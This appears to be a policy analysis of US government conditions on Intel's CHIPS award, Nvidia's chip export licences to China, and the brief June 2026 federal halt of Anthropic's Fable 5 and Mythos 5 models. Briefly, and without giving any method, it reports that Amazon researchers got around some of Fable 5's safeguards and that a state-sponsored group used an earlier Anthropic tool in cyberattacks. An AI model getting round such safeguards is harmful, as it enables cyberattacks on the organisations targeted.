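Like the World Bank's newer loans, the award paid only for what the recipient had already done. Under Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), each milestone also had a final date after which Intel could no longer claim the payment. The arrangement worked at first. Intel (2025) reported in its quarterly results that it had reached its initial milestones and received $1.1 billion in late 2024 and another $1.1 billion in January 2025.

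### The conversion into shares

On 7 August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. Tan met him at the White House four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10%. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay the remaining $5.7 billion of the award without waiting for the milestones. It would also pay the $3.2 billion already promised under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for national security, as Intel did the work.

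In return, Intel issued about 275 million shares to the Commerce Department and placed another 159 million in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrived. The department must generally vote as Intel's board recommends. It also received a warrant to buy 241 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business, known as the foundry, falls below 51% within five years.

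A later filing, also titled Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), contains the amended award. Intel and the department deleted the milestones, the profit sharing, the reporting requirements and most other obligations. They also redefined "completion" of the projects as spending at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs across all the projects combined, and Intel certified that it had already spent that much. Intel could therefore satisfy the definition without finishing the Ohio factory. The amendment also lets Intel move award money between projects, with a limit of $3 billion for any one project.

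The restrictions on expansion and joint research abroad remained, as did a ban on using the award for dividends or buybacks. The department can still demand repayment if Intel breaches these obligations. It also kept the right to recover money if Intel fails to complete a project on time, but the new definition of completion gives that right little practical effect.

In Intel's press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration remained committed to American dominance in artificial intelligence and to national security. Intel said ending the profit-sharing and recovery provisions on the money it had already received would "create permanency of capital". Neither Lutnick nor the company described the change as a response to a missed milestone.

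### The shareholding in 2026

In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department to undo the deal. The department had the case moved to a federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026), and the defendants asked the court to dismiss it in May. Documents from the case describe a call on 18 August 2025 in which a department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said Intel's board could refuse, but that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) agrees with Paisner that this was extortion.

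Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated better terms, got the money sooner and gave Washington a financial interest in the company's success (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*). The department argues that the CHIPS Act lets it enter into such transactions "as may be necessary". The Council on Foreign Relations is more doubtful in *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, noting that earlier governments used these laws for grants and loans rather than shareholdings. Intel warned investors in August 2025 that a court, Congress or the executive could later find the deal unauthorised.

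In August 2026 Intel raised $20 billion by selling new shares at $95 each. The government did not buy any, so its percentage stake shrank. Asianet Newsable, citing Semafor, reported in *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971* that Lutnick approved the sale after Tan contacted him. If so, the government has more influence than its formally passive stake implies. Intel planned to use some of the money for the Ohio factory, which was behind schedule.

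The value of the government's stake has swung widely. Intel's shares reached $142.35 in June, then fell to $65.76 on 30 October after the company forecast weak sales, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). The Los Angeles Times valued the stake at $27.1 billion at the 1 December closing price of $62.54, but that figure includes the shares in escrow. Intel released about 24 million of those in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the shares the government had clearly received to roughly 299 million, worth about $18.7 billion at that price.

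### Leverage or ownership

Critics can argue that the government gave up its leverage over what Intel builds. Under the 2024 terms, Intel would have had to make progress in Ohio to collect the $1.5 billion meant for the factory there. Intel now has the money, so the department can no longer withhold a milestone payment if the factory falls further behind. The department also gave up Intel's regular reports without gaining a board seat or any information rights as a shareholder. It could begin selling its shares from August 2026, and if it sells them all, it will also lose the ownership that replaced the old conditions.

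Ownership also gives the government a reason to avoid penalising Intel. If a penalty cut the share price by 10% from its December level, the government would lose about $1.9 billion on the shares it had clearly received. The political consequences could matter more. In August 2025, Hindustan Times' *Inside Intel's Tricky Dance With Trump* described something close to a soft budget constraint when it predicted that Trump would probably have to find more ways to support Intel because he would not want it to fail on his watch.

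The administration's defenders can argue that the government exchanged conditions of doubtful value for shares it can sell. Tan called Intel the only company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced logic chips in the United States. If Intel had run out of money, the government might well have paid whether or not it had met its milestones. Shares also pay more if Intel succeeds, because their gains are not capped as they were under the profit-sharing clause. That clause gave percentages for the projects in Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico, whose awards total $5.94 billion, so with the 75% cap the government could have recovered at most about $4.5 billion.

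Intel also had to give up shares to be released from the conditions. If it would otherwise have earned 70% of the remaining $5.7 billion by meeting milestones, the deal brought it about $1.7 billion in extra cash in return for shares worth $5.7 billion at the agreed price. For the other $4 billion in shares, it got faster payment, freedom from profit sharing and other obligations, and perhaps the administration's goodwill. Intel's strategic importance may have helped it escape the official conditions, but it didn't stop the government from demanding shares instead.

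Government ownership of Intel shares is easiest to defend if the aim was a financial return, because the shares have so far been worth far more than the government's old claim on Intel's profits. But the CHIPS Act was meant to get factories built, and the government lost most of its power to make payment depend on construction. A rising share price doesn't show that Intel is building the factories, since shareholders might gain if Intel cancelled an unprofitable plant.

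The warrant is an exception because it still ties money to something the government wants Intel to do, namely keep its foundry. The threat to exercise it is unusually credible because, at $62.54 a share, the government could gain about $10.2 billion by doing so, mostly at other shareholders' expense. However, the warrant expires in 2030 and would be worth nothing if Intel's shares fell below $20, when Intel might be most tempted to sell the foundry.

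### Which conditions a government can check and enforce

*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) classifies conditions partly by what they require of a firm. A firm may have to provide affordable access to the resulting products, work towards a public goal, share its profits, or reinvest them in research and training. The paper also considers whether conditions are fixed or negotiable, how the government and the firm share risks and rewards, and how the government measures performance. Intel's award included several of these kinds of conditions.

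| Condition in 2024 | After August 2025 | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after milestones | Gone | Easy for buildings, harder for technology |
| Share of project profits | Gone, with shares in Intel instead | Hard for project profits, easy for the share price |
| $35 billion of US research spending | Gone | Fairly easy from company accounts |
| Limits on dividends and buybacks | Covers only award money | Hard, because money is interchangeable |
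| Limits on expansion in China | Still applies | Easy for factories, harder for joint research |

Profit sharing required separate accounts for each project, and Intel could have made a project look less profitable by assigning it more of the company's shared costs. To prevent this, the 2024 agreement required an accountant's certificate and notice of any change in how Intel allocated costs. Holding shares avoids the problem, though their price reflects the whole company rather than the subsidised factories alone.

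A condition that is easy to check may still require very little. The research requirement came to $7 billion a year, while Intel had spent $79 billion worldwide over the previous five years, or nearly $16 billion a year. The limit on using award money for dividends is also weak, because Intel can buy equipment with the award and pay dividends with the cash it saves.

Industrial policies also differ in who assesses performance, as Julia Pamilih notes in a Harvard Kennedy School article on the taxonomy. In 2024 the department had to confirm that Intel had reached a milestone before paying. For the $5.7 billion in 2025, it relied on a certificate from Intel about the company's own spending.

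Even a condition that officials can check easily may not last if they can renegotiate it. The original agreement allowed amendments, and within nine months the department and Intel had amended it to remove the milestones. They kept the restrictions on expansion and joint research abroad, which the CHIPS Act requires. The department still decides whether to act on a breach of those restrictions, but it cannot remove them without Congress.

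## Conditions on exports of AI chips

The Commerce Department has more freedom with export licences than with CHIPS Act awards. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may send advanced technology abroad, and a 2018 law lets BIS change its rules without asking for public comment. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the government tightened, loosened and then tightened again the terms on which Chinese companies could use chips from Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. A licence is an unusual kind of state support, because it costs the government no money and the recipient may pay for it.

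### The H20 licences of 2025

The United States has barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI chips to China since 2022, so the company designed a weaker one, the H20, to comply with the rules. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence for the H20 as well, according to Fortune (2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus chips and purchase commitments, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). The charge resulted from a change in the rules rather than a violation of them.

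In late July the administration reversed course as part of a trade truce with China. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. This payment is a price rather than a performance standard, since it does nothing to keep the chips away from China's military. It lowers *c*, the cost of the support in the earlier test of credibility, which gives the government a financial reason to keep the licences in force.

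The deal earned very little. In late August, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had not yet shipped anything under them. Beijing had meanwhile told Chinese companies to stop buying the chips because of security concerns, which left about 700,000 H20s idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. By November, Nvidia had made only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, of which the government's 15% share would be $7.5 million.

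### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% payment. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). AMD's comparable chip received the same terms. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

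The government collects the 25% as a tariff. The chips, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, must enter the United States for inspection before they go to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Standard's *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump* reports that many people see the official requirement to test the chips in an American laboratory as a way to collect this money. The test may still be useful for security, but the tariff revenue would give the government a reason to require it even if it weren't.

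Nvidia had lobbied for months to sell the H200. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, argued that export controls shut American companies out of China and encouraged Chinese ones to develop replacements. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued similarly in its announcement of the new policy that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, the sales serve American strategy because Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's second-best chips have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. A group of Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's military and make its cyberattacks more effective. Both effects are possible, and a government would have to compare their size to know whether it gained overall.

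It's also unclear whose strategic importance mattered, since the administration would have issued the same licences whether it was responding to Nvidia or to China. The Independent attributes the approval partly to Nvidia's growing power and Huang's close relationship with Trump. But the decision followed an October 2025 truce between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. When members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about that truce in February 2026, he mentioned China's "weaponization" of rare earths and other critical minerals. If the administration relaxed its controls to secure minerals, China was the strategically important party, and Nvidia benefited from a bargain between two governments.

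### The January 2026 rule

BIS used to presume that it would refuse a licence for a chip like the H200. Since 15 January 2026 it has judged each application on its merits if the chip falls below two performance limits and the exporter supplies the required certificates. One limit is 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The table summarises the main conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

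| Condition | Who verifies it | Did Nvidia contest it? | What is known of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports must not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them | Nvidia certifies it with supporting data | Not publicly | Unclear, since American buyers are waiting for newer chips |
| China may receive at most 50% of the amount shipped to US customers | Nvidia supplies the figures | Not publicly | Unclear without public shipment figures |
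| An independent laboratory must test every shipment | A US laboratory with no stake in the sale | Not publicly | Unclear, since the certificates go to BIS |
| The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely | The Chinese buyer, which reports through Nvidia | It had not accepted the draft terms in early February 2026 | Ten buyers received approval, but the final terms are not public |
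| No military use or military users | Nvidia confirms it, relying partly on the buyer | Not publicly | Unclear |

BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certificates by any method it thinks appropriate. Meeting all the conditions does not guarantee a licence. If an applicant fails one, BIS returns to a presumption of refusal but can still grant the licence.

The most independent check is on a chip's speed, which is also the easiest thing to measure. A laboratory needs to test only a sample from each batch. Testing can't show who will use the chip a year later, so the government depends on a Chinese company's description of its customers, which it receives from an American company that profits from the sale. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026) describes a letter in which the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat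 Elizabeth Warren objected to licensing decisions based on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome". They wanted BIS to pause and review the licences for China and Southeast Asia. Officials could reply that any check on end users has to begin with what the buyer knows, and that the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the applications.

The volume cap is looser than it sounds because it is based on all US shipments since the chip first went on sale. If US customers had bought 2 million H200s and then switched entirely to newer models, Nvidia could still send up to 1 million to China. The cap therefore restricts a new chip much more than an old one.

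The supply condition may be harder to meet. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese clients that it planned to add production capacity for the H200. The H200 and the newer Blackwell chips use the same TSMC manufacturing process, according to an Institute for Progress report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). Unless TSMC has spare capacity, making new H200s for China uses capacity that could have produced Blackwell chips, which American customers might have bought. The rule allows for normal delivery times, and selling chips already in stock diverts nothing, so this is not evidence of a breach. But a company with a long waiting list could certify that it had met the condition only by interpreting it generously.

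At a House hearing in January, Bill Huizenga, a Republican, supported the rule but warned that rules "are only as good as your willingness to enforce them", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

### Bargaining over the terms

Nvidia applauded the January policy for striking "a thoughtful balance", but was less happy with the detailed licences. The Standard reported that by early February the government was willing to let ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, buy H200s, but that Nvidia had not accepted the government's wording of the requirement to check customers. Nvidia denied that customer checks were the problem. It said that it was an intermediary and could not accept or reject terms on its buyers' behalf, and that the conditions had to be "commercially practical" or the buyers would go elsewhere.

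Lutnick told a congressional hearing on 10 February that the State Department had helped to write the terms and that "those terms Nvidia must live with" (Alper and Lawder, 2026, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*). When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the restrictions, he deferred to Trump.

The process is usually less one-sided than Lutnick's statement suggests. The Commerce Department normally sends proposed conditions to the applicant, which may suggest changes for the agencies to consider. Because the final terms are not public, outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia won any concessions on customer checks. The government did add at least one restriction, a limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese buyer. Officials were considering the limit in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese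 Buyer* (2026), and the licences reported in May contained it.

### What stopped the sales

Nvidia had hoped to start shipping H200s by mid-February 2026 and expected initial orders of 40,000 to 80,000 chips. The US held up the shipments at first. In early February the licences were still waiting for a security review, and Chinese customers would not place orders until they knew the conditions, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* (2026).

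Beijing then became the larger obstacle. On 22 April Lutnick told a Senate committee that Chinese companies had bought no H200s because their government wanted them to invest in domestic chips. By mid-May the US had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*.

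In November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Beijing had approved about 10,000 chips each for several large internet companies. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips shipped there lawfully already had a US licence and lacked only Beijing's approval.

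Under the American terms, ten buyers could have bought up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in total. China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, according to a July report in The Information that CNA cites. If both figures are right, sales would have been no higher without the American cap.

Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20, months before BIS introduced its laboratory tests and volume cap. This suggests that Beijing would have restricted the H200 even on easier American terms, although the comparison is imperfect because the H20 was much weaker and China gave up less by refusing it. Beijing had its own conditions in mind, including a proposal to make companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200. Officials also wanted companies to use the H200 for training models and to prefer Chinese processors for running them.

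American conditions may still have made Beijing more reluctant. The chips had to pass through the United States, partly so that Washington could collect its 25%, and Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities as a result. Engadget, citing Reuters, also reports that unspecified changes on the American side prompted Beijing's guidance to buyers. So the US terms probably caused much of the delay until May and a little of what followed, but China's refusal stopped most of the chips that never arrived.

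Nvidia did sell some chips to China, reporting $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That figure covers all products in the Hopper family, not only the H200 (Financial Express, 2026). If the tariff applied to the full amount, the government collected about $600 million. Prices in CNA's report suggest that a year earlier, servers on China's unofficial market cost roughly $37,500 for each H200 they contained. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, about a tenth of the number in Hong Kong.

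On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China. She did not say why, or whether the decision was permanent. Beijing's refusal, pressure from Congress and caution on Nvidia's board could each explain the halt, so it does not show that the American conditions worked. The change was also smaller than the headlines implied, because Nvidia had already left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast in August, and Chinese companies had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia product that the controls allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

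The January conditions have hardly been tested because so few chips reached mainland China. In May, Senator Chris Coons was still asking Lutnick how many H200s the department had licensed and how many Nvidia had shipped (Senator Coons's office, 2026). Chip licences have no public record like the one the World Bank keeps of its loan conditions.

### The remote-access rule

A Chinese developer could rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use chips that Nvidia is not allowed to ship to China. BIS had earlier advised that a service which only provides computing power was not subject to its export rules. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, largely bars such rentals without a BIS licence.

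Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip at the January rule's performance limit has a TPP of just under 21,000, so about 570 of them would reach the threshold. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one large customer among several small linked sites.

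The rule also applies after delivery. A data centre that bought chips to serve a German bank needs permission to rent them later to a large Chinese developer. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them to BIS. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

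The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the buyer, model and quantity, according to National Law Review (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The limits on remote access, however, contain no exception for data centres run by American companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

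BIS also used the rule to rescind most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing requirements for chips, and controlled the export of some AI models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. It then left the rule in the regulations for 18 months. Unlike an official who waives a condition on Egypt's aid, BIS did not have to justify an exception for each recipient.

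The new rule is narrower than the one it replaced but stricter in places. According to WilmerHale, the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export small orders without a licence up to a limit more than twice the new threshold of 12 million TPP.

### Whether the rule went against Nvidia's interests

The November rule seems at first to be good evidence that a government can tighten controls on a firm it needs. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). That is about 10% to 14% of a year's sales at the latest quarterly rate, and far more than Nvidia was earning from the H200 in China.

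Kress disagreed, saying the rule would not affect total revenue because customers were already waiting for Nvidia's newest chips. If she is right, a chip that cannot go to a data centre with Chinese tenants will go to someone else. The rule would then be weak evidence of how the government treats a leading firm when their interests really conflict. Executives have a reason to reassure investors, but a shortage of chips would make her claim plausible. Nvidia would lose more if supply caught up with demand.

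The exemption in the five countries also protects some of Nvidia's largest customers. Nvidia invoiced $10.1 billion through Singapore in the quarter it reported in August 2025, but it told investors that it almost always shipped those products elsewhere, and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre products billed there. Where supplies are short, American buyers may gain from restrictions on their foreign competitors, so the government can be strict with one important firm while it helps others.

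Nvidia's access to the White House had also changed when Huang, its most effective lobbyist, left the company the week before the rule came out. His departure might have made it easier for officials to issue the rule, but it was probably not the main cause, because the rule is 132 pages long and lawyers had been expecting it for some time.

A change in who made the decision may matter more. BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. Egypt lost military aid in a similar way, when a senator blocked money that the administration wanted to release. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight, which would have made it harder for the administration to be lenient towards Nvidia.

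Two earlier decisions strengthen the case. The H20 restriction of April 2025 cost Nvidia billions of dollars while Huang was still in charge, although the administration reversed it within months. The refusal to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China has lasted longer. Nvidia asked for permission, but Trump never gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In April 2026 Lutnick told senators that the United States would not sell China its best chips "under any circumstance". The government has kept this important limit against the firm's wishes, but relaxed others when it wanted an agreement with Beijing.

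It could do so again. Trump was due to meet Xi on the day the November rule took effect, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. A bill to give BIS power over remote access has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that the existing statute authorises everything in the rule. As with the Intel shares, the administration may have to defend its authority after acting.

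These decisions changed the conditions for future sales rather than punishing a company for breaking existing ones. The November rule may lead to a better test of enforcement. BIS maintains that an older rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has urged companies that never obtained one to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable, so companies may prefer to fight them rather than come forward. If BIS penalises small foreign operators but settles quietly with the largest suppliers, the pattern would resemble the one Karpoff and colleagues found among defence contractors.

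## Federal control over the release of AI models

Five months before the remote-access rule, the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. Until June 2026, developers had not needed permission to offer a model to foreigners. Such permission is state support in the same sense as a chip licence.

On 2 June President Trump signed a milder measure, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models. Developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other early users received it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the lobbying firm BGR called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also stated that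 the section creating the scheme did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

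Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to give foreign nationals access to either model, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

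On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models.

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Anthropic's earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

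The government's best argument is that the safeguards limited the use of a model that could help carry out cyberattacks. An official who learns that one safeguard has failed can't know over a weekend whether the others will hold. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model with more protection. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used an earlier Anthropic tool to attack about thirty organisations, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The administration also maintains that Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

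The order's legal basis was weaker. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The executive order of 2 June was little help to critics, because its sentence about licensing limits only the section on voluntary testing, not agencies' other powers.

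### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic, which The Indian Express (2026) quotes from a copy that Reuters saw.

| Commitment | How specific it is | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Proactively detect and address security risks" in the models | Sets no acceptable level of risk | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models |
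| "Work diligently" with the government on standards and releases, including for future models | Asks for effort, with no required result | The officials who work with Anthropic |
| Tell the government of "any malicious activity" | Fairly clear, though people can disagree about what is malicious | Mostly Anthropic, which monitors how people use its models |

In its own announcement, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for their research. It did not say how early the access would be or how much compute it would provide.

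The most measurable part of the settlement was a fix that Anthropic had already made. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new safeguards, which CAISI tested, also block more harmless requests from programmers.

The three commitments, as Reuters quotes them, specify no penalty for a breach. The penalties that Lutnick threatened on 12 June were for giving foreigners access without a licence, and Anthropic no longer needs one. A breach could still lead to a new licence requirement. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved users "at any time".

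This gives the government a severe penalty, but one that it could also impose on a developer that had kept its promises. Let *q* be the chance of that happening. In the earlier model of compliance, keeping a promise then yields (1 − *q*)*V* − *k*, and breaking it still yields (1 − *p*)*V*. The developer complies when

(*p* − *q*)*V* ≥ *k*.

If access to the market is worth 20 and the chance of a penalty after a breach is 50%, the developer will accept promises that cost it up to 10. If it also faces a 30% chance (*q*) of losing access without a breach, it will accept only those that cost up to 4. Vague commitments probably raise *q*, because an official who wants to reimpose the licence can easily find that the developer was not diligent enough. Such commitments also give the developer a reason to please officials in ways unrelated to safety.

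### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted restrictions without receiving such an order. CNA reported that on 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and delayed the full launch at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes the developer, without naming OpenAI, as calling the arrangement a "short-term step". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

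Under the executive order, developers and officials would also choose early users together, but the agencies had until 1 August to design that scheme, so OpenAI accepted something like it before it existed. OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, which gave it good reason to treat a request as an order. In the earlier test of credibility, this effect on other developers is *r*, the gain in reputation. However, the government had been discussing early testing with developers for weeks before it acted against Anthropic, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway.

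Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already excluded after a dispute over military uses of its models. The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 weaken that suspicion, since the government also wanted to limit a competitor's release. They don't remove it, because OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product it was already selling.

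### Whether the halt could have lasted

The events of June show that the US government can halt an important developer's product at short notice. Although investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, the company removed a model it described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" after one letter, without waiting for a court to rule. Even on 30 June, with the controls lifted, it was still coordinating with the government on when its other partners could use Mythos 5.

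A less flattering interpretation is that continuing the standoff would have harmed the government too much. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a return to the status quo. The government first restored access for the users whose work mattered most to it, including organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so it should have come back last if the government had considered only the danger of each model. It came back first, probably in part because of its value to American defenders, although officials could also control its users more easily than Fable 5's.

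A third possibility is that the government ended the controls because it got what it wanted. Anthropic had blocked the reported technique by then, and a giver that restores support after the recipient corrects a fault is enforcing its conditions normally. But Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that good, the fix cannot have reduced the danger much, and the harm caused by the halt becomes a more plausible reason for ending it.

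Federal contracts gave the government little leverage over Anthropic. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, put the company's Defense Department award at up to $200 million, about 0.4% of the $47 billion in annualised revenue it reported in May, although Bove writes that it relies heavily on federal contracts. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public was a stronger reason to settle. It had filed the first documents on 1 June, and investors would probably pay less for a company whose best products the government might switch off again.

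A developer that could not or would not repair a fault would provide a better test, because the damage to the government's interests would grow as the halt went on. European officials had already complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without frontier developers to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a partial substitute. If American allies follow that advice, American companies would lose customers during a long halt. The eighteen-day halt was too short to show how much of this damage the government would accept.

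### The White House accord

By September the administration preferred to seek promises from AI companies rather than give them orders. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

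Each company made four promises, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Promise | Who checks it under the accord | Date agreed in December |
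|---|---|---|
| Monitor models for dangerous capabilities, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | The company's own team and an outside auditor or evaluator | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Give an internal team the power to check these controls and fix problems | A committee of the company's board | 31 December 2026 |
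| Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | The same committee | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this | The accord names nobody | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as it intended. The December dates make this more likely at first, because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards.

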